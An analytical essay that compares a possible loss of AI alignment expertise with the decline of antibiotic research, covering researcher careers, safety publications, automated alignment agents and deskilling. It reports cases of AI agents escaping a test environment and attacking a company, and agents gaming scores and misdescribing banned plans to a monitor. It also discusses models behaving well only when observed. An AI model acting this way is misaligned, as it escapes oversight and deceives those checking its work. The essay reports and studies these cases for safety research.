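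The source for the three men's moves is Machine Brief, a minor website, but the moves are widely known. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Vallone, who left later than the others, now works under Leike. At OpenAI she led research on how a model should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on it.

Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic to work on alignment, so at least two of Goldman's ten stayed in the field in their next job. Sutskever's company aims to make AI safe but is also trying to build a superintelligence, so he could be counted as staying or leaving. Goldman does not say where the other seven went. The share who stayed could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, which is too wide a range to compare with CARB-X's finding that 18% of antibiotic researchers were still in their field after five years.

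There seems to be no systematic study of alignment researchers' careers. One would not be hard to do for OpenAI, because Kokotajlo's group of about 30 is small enough to trace by name and the earliest departures were recent. Whoever did the study would have to decide in advance what counts as staying in the field, since someone who trains models at a rival company uses many of the same skills for a different purpose.

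The traced cases do show that other employers were hiring. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, describes a move in the opposite direction. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from an Anthropic safety team as its head of preparedness, a job it had advertised with base pay of up to $555,000. When one company recruits another's staff, the field keeps their expertise and only the old employer loses it, but antibiotic chemists had few such offers.

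Colleagues have also left together. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with nine other former OpenAI employees, partly because of disagreements over safety, according to Gizmodo. Like the AstraZeneca scientists who formed Entasis, they kept working together, and by McAleese's count Anthropic now employs more safety researchers than any other company. But while Entasis had only antibiotics to sell, Anthropic also sells a general AI system, which funds its alignment research and competes with it for staff and computing power.

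### How learning from human feedback became a product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest example of alignment research that companies absorbed. It began as an answer to a safety problem. Programmers can't write a formula for "be helpful" or "tidy the room without breaking anything" the way they can for winning a game, and a system that pursues a badly written goal may do something nobody wanted. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Leike, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could instead learn a goal from people's choices.

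A person looks at two attempts, A and B, and picks the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to give each attempt a score r so that the scores predict the choices:

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The predicted chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points more than B. Once the predictions are good, the main system trains on the reward model's scores, which is much faster than asking a person each time, and learns to produce attempts that score highly. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

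The same method solved a commercial problem. A newly trained language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with another question. OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. It reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, also used the method, and other companies soon adopted it. Goldman writes that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models came from researchers who were worried about future ones.

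The meaning of "alignment" changed along with the method. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes alignment with instructions from alignment with values. It notes that in work on language models the term often refers to training a model to follow instructions, adhere to human values and stay within safety limits. A researcher who improves how well a chatbot formats its answers can therefore be doing alignment work in one common sense of the term.

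This skill survived absorption. Many more engineers know how to train models from human feedback than in 2017, and the companies have every reason to keep doing it. Jennifer Leeds, by contrast, kept her job at Novartis but lost her laboratory. The method left open the question of what to do when people can't judge a model's answer, and that is the part at risk. If raters miss a flaw in a long computer program, they reward the model for writing code whose flaws are hard to spot, and the formula above fits their mistakes as closely as their good judgements.

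Customers will complain about some of these errors, such as a program that crashes, and press the company to fix them. They are less likely to notice a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking. Research on that problem competes for staff with work that has a visible return, and a company could cut it back for years before any product got worse. This argument rests on incentives rather than staffing data, since nobody has published figures on how many safety researchers moved to product training.

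Companies can also move people in the other direction. Anthropic said in August 2026 that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. That is nearly four times the 40 safety researchers McAleese counted there, but the work is different. Security engineers protect a model from intruders and, increasingly, block its access to systems it should not touch. They do not study whether it is pursuing the goals its developers intended, and a product engineer would need time to learn how to do that.

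### What company safety teams publish

Published papers give some indication of what safety teams work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classifies 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as safety or reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

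They found that the companies increasingly focused their research on alignment and on testing models before release. Attention to problems that arise once people use a model, such as bias, had declined. They also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, addictive features, false statements by models, and copyright.

Companies were publishing relatively more on alignment and less on the problems of their current products, but this does not rule out absorption, because a paper on making a model follow instructions could count as alignment and also serve the product. Companies also have legal and commercial reasons not to publish what they know about harm to their customers, so a lack of papers on addictive features does not prove a lack of work on them. Vallone's research at OpenAI dealt with a closely related subject. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving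 outside researchers access to data on how people use the models, which would help show whether companies are not doing this research or not publishing it.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) used a much narrower definition. It found only 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, or roughly ten per company per year, and sorted them into nine approaches. An earlier version omitted some papers because of errors in its code. The gap between 80 papers and 1,178 partly reflects different dates and numbers of organisations, but it also shows how much any statement about "safety research" depends on who classifies the papers.

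The three companies had published no papers on two further approaches that academics and non-profits were working on. One was multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. Two years later, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The attack suggests that topics without an obvious commercial use can become urgent faster than a company can train people in them. However, the companies may have started work on multi-agent safety after Delaney's search ended, and more papers might not have prevented the attack.

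Both reviews stop before the reorganisations of 2026, so neither can show whether those changed what OpenAI's researchers study. Papers would be slow to reflect a change, since a team can keep publishing finished work for months after it breaks up, much as Merck still listed many antibiotic projects after it closed Cubist's laboratories.

### What researchers lose when they leave a company

An alignment researcher who leaves a large AI company loses access to its unreleased models, its internal tools and most of their computing power. They also lose the unfinished versions of models saved during training, which show when a behaviour first appeared. Published papers, public code and open-weight models remain available. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and examine how it works internally.

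Open-weight models are enough for a lot of alignment research, including much of interpretability. They are less useful for studying problems that appear only in the most capable systems, if those systems are closed. Outsiders also can't easily test a new way of training a large model, because one attempt may cost more than a university group's yearly budget.

Confidentiality limits how departing researchers can use what they know. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for a "breach of trust". According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information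 and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

The three researchers in the dispute had warned inside OpenAI that new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand. That is a practical problem for alignment research because, since late 2024, many models have written out their reasoning before answering, and researchers can read it for signs of bad intentions. Only people who know the designs can judge how serious the problem is, and a company has strong commercial reasons to keep its designs secret. OpenAI's research leaders have said they agree that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to making sure models can still be monitored.

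Less is public about what companies record and keep. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of AGI. Results the company withholds stay in its files, like the failed compounds that drug companies never described, and a researcher who moves to a rival can't take them.

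Retired models are the nearest equivalent to a microbe collection. When a company withdraws an old model, outsiders who studied it through the company's paid service can no longer repeat their experiments. Keeping the weights costs very little. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The data will not decay as a tube of yeast does, provided someone copies it now and then. Running the model again is expensive because it needs many specialised chips and software that still works with it.

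Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise protects the weights from being deleted to save money or space, but not necessarily from a bankruptcy, when someone else would decide what to keep. It also doesn't give outsiders the right to use them. Pfizer's microbes survived for years in storage, but became useful to other scientists only when a laboratory in Florida received the collection and opened it to them.

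Some AI companies are now letting outside researchers in. Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI ran a trial in which researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems. Such visits could spread tacit knowledge, much as laser physicists learned from a working laboratory, and the visitors would keep that knowledge if the company later closed its safety team. But Anthropic has told its employees not to discuss model architectures with METR, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

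## Whether the antibiotic case carries over to alignment research

Nobody seems to have argued in print that alignment research could lose its expertise the way antibiotic research did. The closest published comparisons address other questions. AI Impacts' *Alexander Fleming antibiotic resistance and relevant lessons for the mitigation of risk* (2023) looks for lessons about AI risk in the history of antibiotic resistance. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* compares the stages of drug development with those of AI development. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that drug companies rarely compete by neglecting safety because testing is mandatory, companies are legally liable, and customers prefer proven drugs.

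An argument from antibiotics to alignment research would need five premises:

1. Alignment research depends on know-how that few people have and that nobody has fully written down.
2. Much of this know-how sits in companies.
3. Companies will redirect or drop alignment work that has no product value.
4. The researchers will then leave the field, not just the company.
5. Nobody could rebuild the capacity in the time available.

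The argument fails if any of these five claims is false. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33% (0.8⁵). That would still be a large risk if society turned out to need the research.

### What alignment researchers know but have not written down

Advice to newcomers often stresses "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions, plan projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) makes a similar point about the whole field. He thinks AI is rapidly taking over the technical work, and that the bottleneck is turning vague worries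 into precise questions and deciding which matter. For example, someone worried that a model behaves well only when observed could count how often it mentions being tested, but that would miss a model that noticed the test and didn't mention it.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *My Research Process* (2025), describes taste as a skill that people can learn through practice, feedback and mentorship, rather than something mysterious. If he is right, losing a few experts need not do permanent damage. But a field loses mentorship when its experienced people leave, and practice teaches some judgements much faster than others. A newcomer finds out within days whether an experiment worked, but may wait years to find out whether the research direction was worth pursuing.

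Some people learn a field mostly by reading, and Nintil's *Scaling tacit knowledge* gives a first-hand example. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over the physicists who tried to copy the TEA laser, because much of the method in alignment research is computer code, which usually runs the same way in another laboratory. The premise is therefore more convincing for judgement than for technique.

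### Why so much depends on the companies

The large AI companies employ a minority of alignment researchers, so closing one company's team would remove a small share of the field. Researchers elsewhere depend on the companies mainly for models and computing power. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reports that universities have plenty of students who want to work on safety.

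Much useful alignment research doesn't need a leading model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran most of their experiments on open-weight models with two to seven billion parameters and trained each for about half an hour on one chip, which a university could afford. But their most realistic test used an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic had.

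### Work that customers will and won't pay for

Economics gives several reasons to expect companies to neglect some alignment research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers, so the company doesn't bear the full cost of that harm. Exploratory safety research also requires money up front, and competitors can use the results for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that companies probably do too little of it. Strauss and colleagues add that findings about harm from a company's own products could hurt its sales or attract regulators.

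*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) offers a reason for optimism. In its model, firms that build services on an AI provider's system bear costs when the system is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. The provider can then profit from investing in safety, and competition among its customers generally increases how much it invests.

The biggest difference between the two cases is that an AI company needs some alignment research to have a product at all, because it can hardly sell a model that ignores instructions or invents facts. Drug companies had no such incentive to keep looking for new antibiotics, which sold poorly.

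The incentive only covers losses that customers bear and can foresee. Suppose a flaw would cost customers $20 million and other people $200 million, and fixing it would cost $50 million. Customers would pay at most $20 million extra for the fix, so the provider would leave the flaw in place even though fixing it would prevent $220 million of harm. If customers can't detect the flaw, they will pay nothing extra. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that customers struggle to judge how safe a system is.

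Companies are therefore likely to keep the alignment work that improves their products and neglect research on rare or hidden failures. They would more often absorb alignment teams into other teams than close them, whereas most of the drug companies closed their antibacterial units.

### Leaving the company or leaving the field

The antibiotic comparison is currently weakest on the supply of researchers. Antibiotic researchers left their field partly because few other employers wanted them, while several of the best-known people who left OpenAI went straight to alignment jobs at Anthropic. Alignment research also attracts many newcomers. According to Transformer, applications to the MATS fellowship have risen about 20-fold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

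This could change quickly, because the employers depend on the same industry. If investment in AI fell, several companies might cut safety research in the same year, and donors who made their money in technology might have less to give. Alignment researchers also have more tempting alternatives than antibacterial microbiologists did, since many could earn a high salary training models for products. A surge in applications adds capacity only as fast as experienced people can train those accepted.

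The forum essay *When is AI safety research harmful* says that it is much easier to stop a research programme than to start one. A commenter replies that the opposite is often true, because people resist ending work they are paid to do, especially if outsiders can't judge its value. Drug companies showed little of this inertia. Merck announced the closure of Cubist's discovery department six weeks after buying the company. The commenter may be right about institutes that live on grants. If so, unprofitable research would be safer at those institutes, but they would also be more likely to continue work that has stopped being useful.

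### How long rebuilding would take

Alignment researchers become experienced much sooner than antibiotic researchers. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people as experienced researchers to compare with their AI agents, and these people had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. By that standard, the field could replace a typical expert in two or three years, provided someone was left to train newcomers. After closing its antibacterial research, Roche took more than a decade to have a promising new drug of its own.

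But alignment researchers may have less time. In March 2026, Africa thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement in alignment research within 18 months. Someone who entered the field that month would still have less than 2.5 years' experience when Africa's forecast period ends in September 2027. If AI systems become much more capable soon after that, most of the people who check their work will be those already in the field or about to enter it.

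Mistakes in alignment research may also do damage before anyone can correct them. Scientists usually discover their errors through later experiments, but a company that wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe may release it before finding the error. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why alignment can't rely on trial and error. Antibiotic resistance, by comparison, has built up over decades, and doctors can watch it spread.

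Alignment expertise may go out of date faster than antibiotic expertise. The outer membrane of Gram-negative bacteria keeps out the same molecules today as it did in 1995, so what a retired chemist knows about it is still useful. An alignment method may become obsolete once companies change how they build models. If alignment expertise lost 30% of its value each year, only about 34% would remain after three years, even if no researchers left.

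Because alignment research changes so fast, losing old knowledge does less damage, but interrupting the work does more. A dispersed team misses the new methods it would have learned by staying active, and that missed learning would be most of the damage.

### What automated researchers have achieved

AI systems that do alignment research themselves could make all of this less important. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Chen and colleagues tested the idea much more widely in August 2026, on ten alignment failures:

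- sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flaw in how a task measures success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Then five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each proposed a way to train a small model, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and ran the training. A separate program scored the model, and the agents read each other's results before trying again. They continued until they stopped improving, for at most 48 hours.

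The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents had to improve a model on three to five tests at once. The score on each test was the share of the gap to 100% that the model closed, so improving from 60% to 80% counted as half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of them is zero. Closing half the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, while an ordinary average would give 33%. The scoring program also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

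On all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved the model's result on a further test hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for a final check also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Tests with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, showed improvement on almost every failure. The agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two later runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

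The 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison is limited, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that picking the best of so many noisy scores exaggerates the result, and they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

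Cost may matter more than the contest. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took eight hours cost up to $1,200. Agents cost about $4 an hour each, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding chips. A funder can therefore get about 150 tested ideas from agents for roughly the price of one untested idea from a human.

Chen and colleagues found that agents performed about equally well in 30 searches that began with a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. Agents in both groups had read the same human research, though, and they closed only 21% of the sycophancy gap without the initial survey, compared with 29% with it. That comparison rests on a single run of each kind, but it suggests that the agents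 were using human expertise in written form.

Their most ambitious experiment asked a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set raised it to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This shows that a small amount of well-chosen training data can improve a model's audit score substantially. It is weaker evidence that automation can replace the company's alignment team, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

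Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Agents also copied the format of a test into their training data or described a banned plan misleadingly. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor recognised. The monitor, which reviewed suspicious cases, was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

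The study's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, those for which good tests already exist. Anthropic's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, drops that limit and adds the word "reliably". The narrower title is the accurate one, because when agents trained a model against only one test, the improvements did not carry over to others. The result therefore depends on people choosing several good tests, and nobody has such tests for a failure that hasn't yet appeared.

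### Who checks the automated researchers

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, study the tasks that Chen and colleagues left out. These tasks have no clear standard of success, and people's judgement on them is systematically unreliable. One is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small, harmless model apply to a large, dangerous one. Another is combining many uncertain results into an estimate of whether the next model is safe.

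They expect AI-written research to contain mistakes that are especially hard to find. Training on people's approval leaves the errors that people miss, and these may also differ from the errors humans make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test's file name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read.

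Similar agents are also likely to make similar mistakes. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Chen and colleagues' agents did tend to choose similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods.

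Bowkis and colleagues' argument also implies limits on what human experts can contribute. If people judge these questions badly, keeping experienced researchers will not make the answers reliable. Future proofs of safety may also be too complex for anyone to follow. But experts would still be better than novices at spotting a shared assumption or a badly designed test, and someone has to develop the methods that would let people check work beyond their own ability.

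Automation therefore replaces part of what the experts do while making their judgement more valuable. Africa concludes that funders should stop paying people to run experiments, because senior researchers with good judgement are becoming more valuable. Stopping could be a mistake in the long run, since most senior researchers developed their judgement by running experiments.

A small drop in the number of researchers a field trains can slowly do a lot of harm. If a field has 100 experienced researchers and each year loses 10% of them and trains ten replacements, it stays the same size. If automation halves the number of replacements, about 80 will be left after five years and 67 after ten. Headcount might still grow as the field hires people to supervise agents.

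### Skill loss among people who rely on AI

The best evidence that AI can interfere with learning comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant, and then everyone took a test without it. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic's summary, and were not significantly faster at the tasks. The largest difference in scores was on debugging, the skill a person most needs to check code written by AI.

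Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Participants who asked it for explanations, or who worked to understand the code it gave them, averaged between 65% and 86%. Those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged between 24% and 39%. These groups contained only a few people each, and participants chose their own approach, so the higher scores may reflect greater curiosity rather than the way they used the assistant.

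Larger experiments found similar effects. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but once it was removed, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that later performance depended more on how much independent reasoning people kept doing than on how often they asked for help. All these studies used brief tasks, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or whether people make up for it over several years in a job.

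Evidence from doctors who already have the skill is more mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced specialists in Poland who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths, the specialists found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per examination also did not fall significantly.

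A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI system. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was precise enough to make a loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, though it counted a somewhat different kind of growth. The seven less experienced doctors did better while using the system, but neither gained nor lost skill afterwards. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their result is less certain.

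AI may even help some beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with computer-aided detection later did better on their own than those who trained without it. The study used past records from only six doctors. A plausible reason for the contrast with programming is that the medical system points to a suspicious spot for the doctor to examine, while a coding assistant can do the whole task.

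None of these studies involved alignment researchers. Together, they suggest that automation threatens the training of new experts more than the skills of existing ones, and that the threat is greatest when the AI system does the whole job. A training programme could reduce this threat by having newcomers design and debug some experiments themselves before delegating the rest to agents.

### Measures that would reveal absorption

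No single measure would reliably detect both abandonment and absorption. A headcount can show that researchers have left, but not that those who remain are spending their time on product work. A team of 40 that spends half its time on product work still has 40 members but does only as much alignment research as a full-time team of 20.

| Measure | Abandonment | Absorption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
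| Number of safety staff | Usually visible | Hidden | Companies define "safety" differently |
| Share of leavers still in the field after two job changes | Visible | Hidden, because nobody has left | Takes years and involves few people |
| Share of alignment papers with no use in a current product | Partly visible | Visible | Papers appear months after the work |
| Share of staff time and computing power spent on such research | Visible | Visible | Only the company has the figures |
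| Number of teams whose main members still work together | Visible | Visible if members change projects | Requires names and interviews |

Small samples make the career measure imprecise. About 14 of OpenAI's 30 or so safety researchers had left by August 2024. If seven of those 14 were still in the field after two more jobs, the underlying retention rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%. Pooling data from several companies would narrow that range.

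Paper counts are also hard to interpret. Delaney's review found roughly ten safety papers per company per year, so a drop from five papers without product use to three would mean very little. A study of how models deceive users could be classified as having a product use or not, so two people who don't know the year or the company would have to classify each paper. A steady decline over several years at several companies would still be a useful warning.

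Staff time and computing power spent on alignment research would give the earliest warning of a decline, because they fall before publications do. A company could report both each year, and an outside auditor could check the figures against project records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits of leading AI developers, with secure access to unpublished information. The audits would cover companies' safety practices and claims, which could include claims about how much alignment research they do.

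### Keeping the capacity outside the companies

Independent institutes would protect the field's people, who are the most important part of its capacity. An institute can keep a team together when a company changes strategy, as Merck's former laboratory in Spain did after it became a non-profit centre. Its staff can also publish unwelcome conclusions. For example, several AI companies hope to rely on automated alignment, which Bowkis and colleagues criticised in work from a government institute. But independence does not guarantee survival, since governments cut budgets and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ended its technical research without any company's involvement. Several institutes with different funders would be safer than one large one.

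Alignment researchers who left the AI companies would need access to the newest models to keep their skills up to date. Audits could provide some of that access and would also create jobs outside the companies that use their expertise. But if a company closed its alignment research programme, auditors could not easily continue it, because judging an experiment takes different resources from running one.

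Public computing power would help small experiments much more than experiments on the scale of leading models. Chen and colleagues studied 1,601 training runs of half an hour each, which add up to about 800 hours, or a little over a month on one chip, not counting the computing needed to test the results. A shared public facility could support hundreds of such projects. It could not match the 100,000 chips needed to train a leading model, so researchers would still depend on companies for experiments at that scale. Computers alone also would not help a field that had lost its experienced people.

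A spin-off such as AstraZeneca's Entasis suits a team that its company is about to shut down. Entasis could hope to sell a drug, but a team that studies hidden deception in AI models may have nothing to sell. It would need a long-term grant or a contract to test other companies' models. If it built its own commercial model, it would face the same pressures as the company it left. Pfizer's best people left before Spellberg could hire them, so a funder should also agree on terms with the company before it shuts the team down.

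Open archives are the cheapest remedy for lost expertise. Anthropic has published the software behind its automated researchers for others to use. The short papers these agents write before each experiment could be a good format for human researchers too, because they record what someone tried and why, whether or not it worked. Drug companies left few such records. An archive would be more useful in alignment than in antibiotics if AI agents keep benefiting from written research, but it would preserve less of the judgement that experienced researchers use to decide what to test.

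Another option is to make companies pay for research they would not do alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers requiring AI companies to buy liability insurance from an insurer they jointly own. The companies would in effect share the cost of safety research that benefits them all, so none could leave the bill to its competitors. But insurers are best at pricing harms that happen often enough to produce claims, so they might fund research on privacy breaches and neglect the rare, hidden failures that companies already have the least reason to study.

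Funders with a limited budget would probably do best to pay for archives now, support experienced researchers at several institutes for long enough to train others, and secure those researchers' access to new models. Large public computing projects can wait until they are in place. Spin-off agreements cost little to prepare, so companies and funders could draft them while the teams still exist.
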